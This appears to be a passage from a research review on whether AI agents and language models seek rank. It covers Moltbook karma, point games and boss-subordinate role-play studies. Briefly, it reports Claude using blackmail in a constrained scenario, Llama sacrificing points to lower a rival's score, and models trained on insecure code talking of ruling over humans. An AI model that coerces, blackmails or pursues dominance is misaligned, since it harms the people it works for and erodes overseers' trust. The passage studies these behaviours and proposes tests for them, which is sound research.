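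### Agents competing for votes

Since January 2026, researchers have also been able to watch agents in a more open setting on Moltbook, a social network modelled on Reddit where AI agents post, comment and vote. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) counts more than two million registered agents. Each has a karma score that works as a public reputation, and *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) describes a karma leaderboard on the home page.

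*Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (2026) found that a small minority of agents on Moltbook have most of the followers, as on human social networks. Agents with more karma tended to have more followers (r = 0.43), but being more active did not seem to bring more influence. The study takes this as a sign that agents reward reliability and filter out noise. Alternatively, agents whose posts appear near the top may get more votes and followers simply because more agents see them.

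Agents may follow others who are already popular, much as people copied popular members in the coloured-dot experiment by Morgan and colleagues. An unequal distribution of followers therefore doesn't show that any agent was seeking them.

Other observations suggest that agents are not especially sociable. *How Agents Represent Humans* (2026) summarises studies which found that agents' interactions are shallow and their language is more detached than that of human communities. *MoltNet* (2026) found that agents' motives and responses to incentives resemble people's in some ways and differ in others. An agent trying hard to build a reputation would probably build relationships with other agents rather than post and move on, though shallow posts can win many votes on human sites too.

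It is also unclear whose behaviour these studies record. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) acknowledges disputes about whether all the accounts belong to agents and how involved people are. An owner could tell an agent to collect as much karma as possible, and its posts would then reflect the owner's wish for attention.

Researchers could still run a useful experiment on a site like this. They would give their own agents no instructions about karma and hide the scores from a random half of them. If the agents that could see their scores gradually changed what they wrote to win more votes, their standing would be affecting their behaviour. Another group would see a score unrelated to reputation, such as post length, to rule out a general habit of improving any visible number.

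### Role-play, obedience or a wish for rank?

A disposition should appear without an assigned role, and most of these experiments don't meet that standard. Barkett told the copies who was in charge, and the boss-and-subordinate study gave every character a job. The games in *neuralFOMO* didn't assign a rank, but they included a named rival, a score and a question about whether the model wanted to switch. Moltbook displays a leaderboard. Forced choices about power avoid these problems, but they only record what a model says.

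Models respond to rank when they rate films, choose pronouns and are given arguments, so sensitivity to an assigned rank is fairly general. Their competitiveness varies more with the task. Llama and Grok seemed to switch which of them was more competitive between the point games and the office scenes.

*neuralFOMO* comes closest to varying a model's standing while keeping the task the same. The options stayed fixed, and the model was told that it was ahead or behind. Some models became more aggressive when they were behind. But their standing also showed how the evaluation was going, so they may have been trying to do well on the task as they understood it. A fairer comparison would offer the same options but give the points to two charities. A model that still chose D when one charity was behind would not be protecting its own rank.

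The point games also give some evidence on whether models keep competing when they lose something by it. Llama gave up many of its own points to lower its rival's score. No experiment on flattery or overclaiming has shown a model making a comparable sacrifice. But Llama lost only points, and it gave them up even when this reduced its lead. A better test would make the points useful for the model's task, for example by exchanging them for more time to finish it.

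Obedience best explains Barkett's results, and role-play best explains those of the boss-and-subordinate study. The point games suggest that some models readily treat an evaluation as a contest, but they don't show that those models want to outrank others when nobody has set one up.

There is even less evidence that models coerce others when the setting doesn't encourage it. Researchers gave Llama the option of taking points from its rival. Claude used blackmail in a scenario designed to leave it few other options. The small networks that learned to play Chicken formed a pecking order without any prompt, but their rewards favored aggression. Models trained on insecure code came closer to an unprompted wish for dominance when they spoke of ruling over humans, but only after that unusual training.

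None of the studies of rank counted threats, which would be the most direct evidence. Vijjini and colleagues have published their simulated conversations, so researchers could search them for bosses who respond to disagreement by bringing up pay, performance reviews or dismissal. They also include conversations between equals, such as two principals. If only bosses made threats, the role would be the likely cause. Threats between equals would be more worrying, because neither character's job gave it power over the other.
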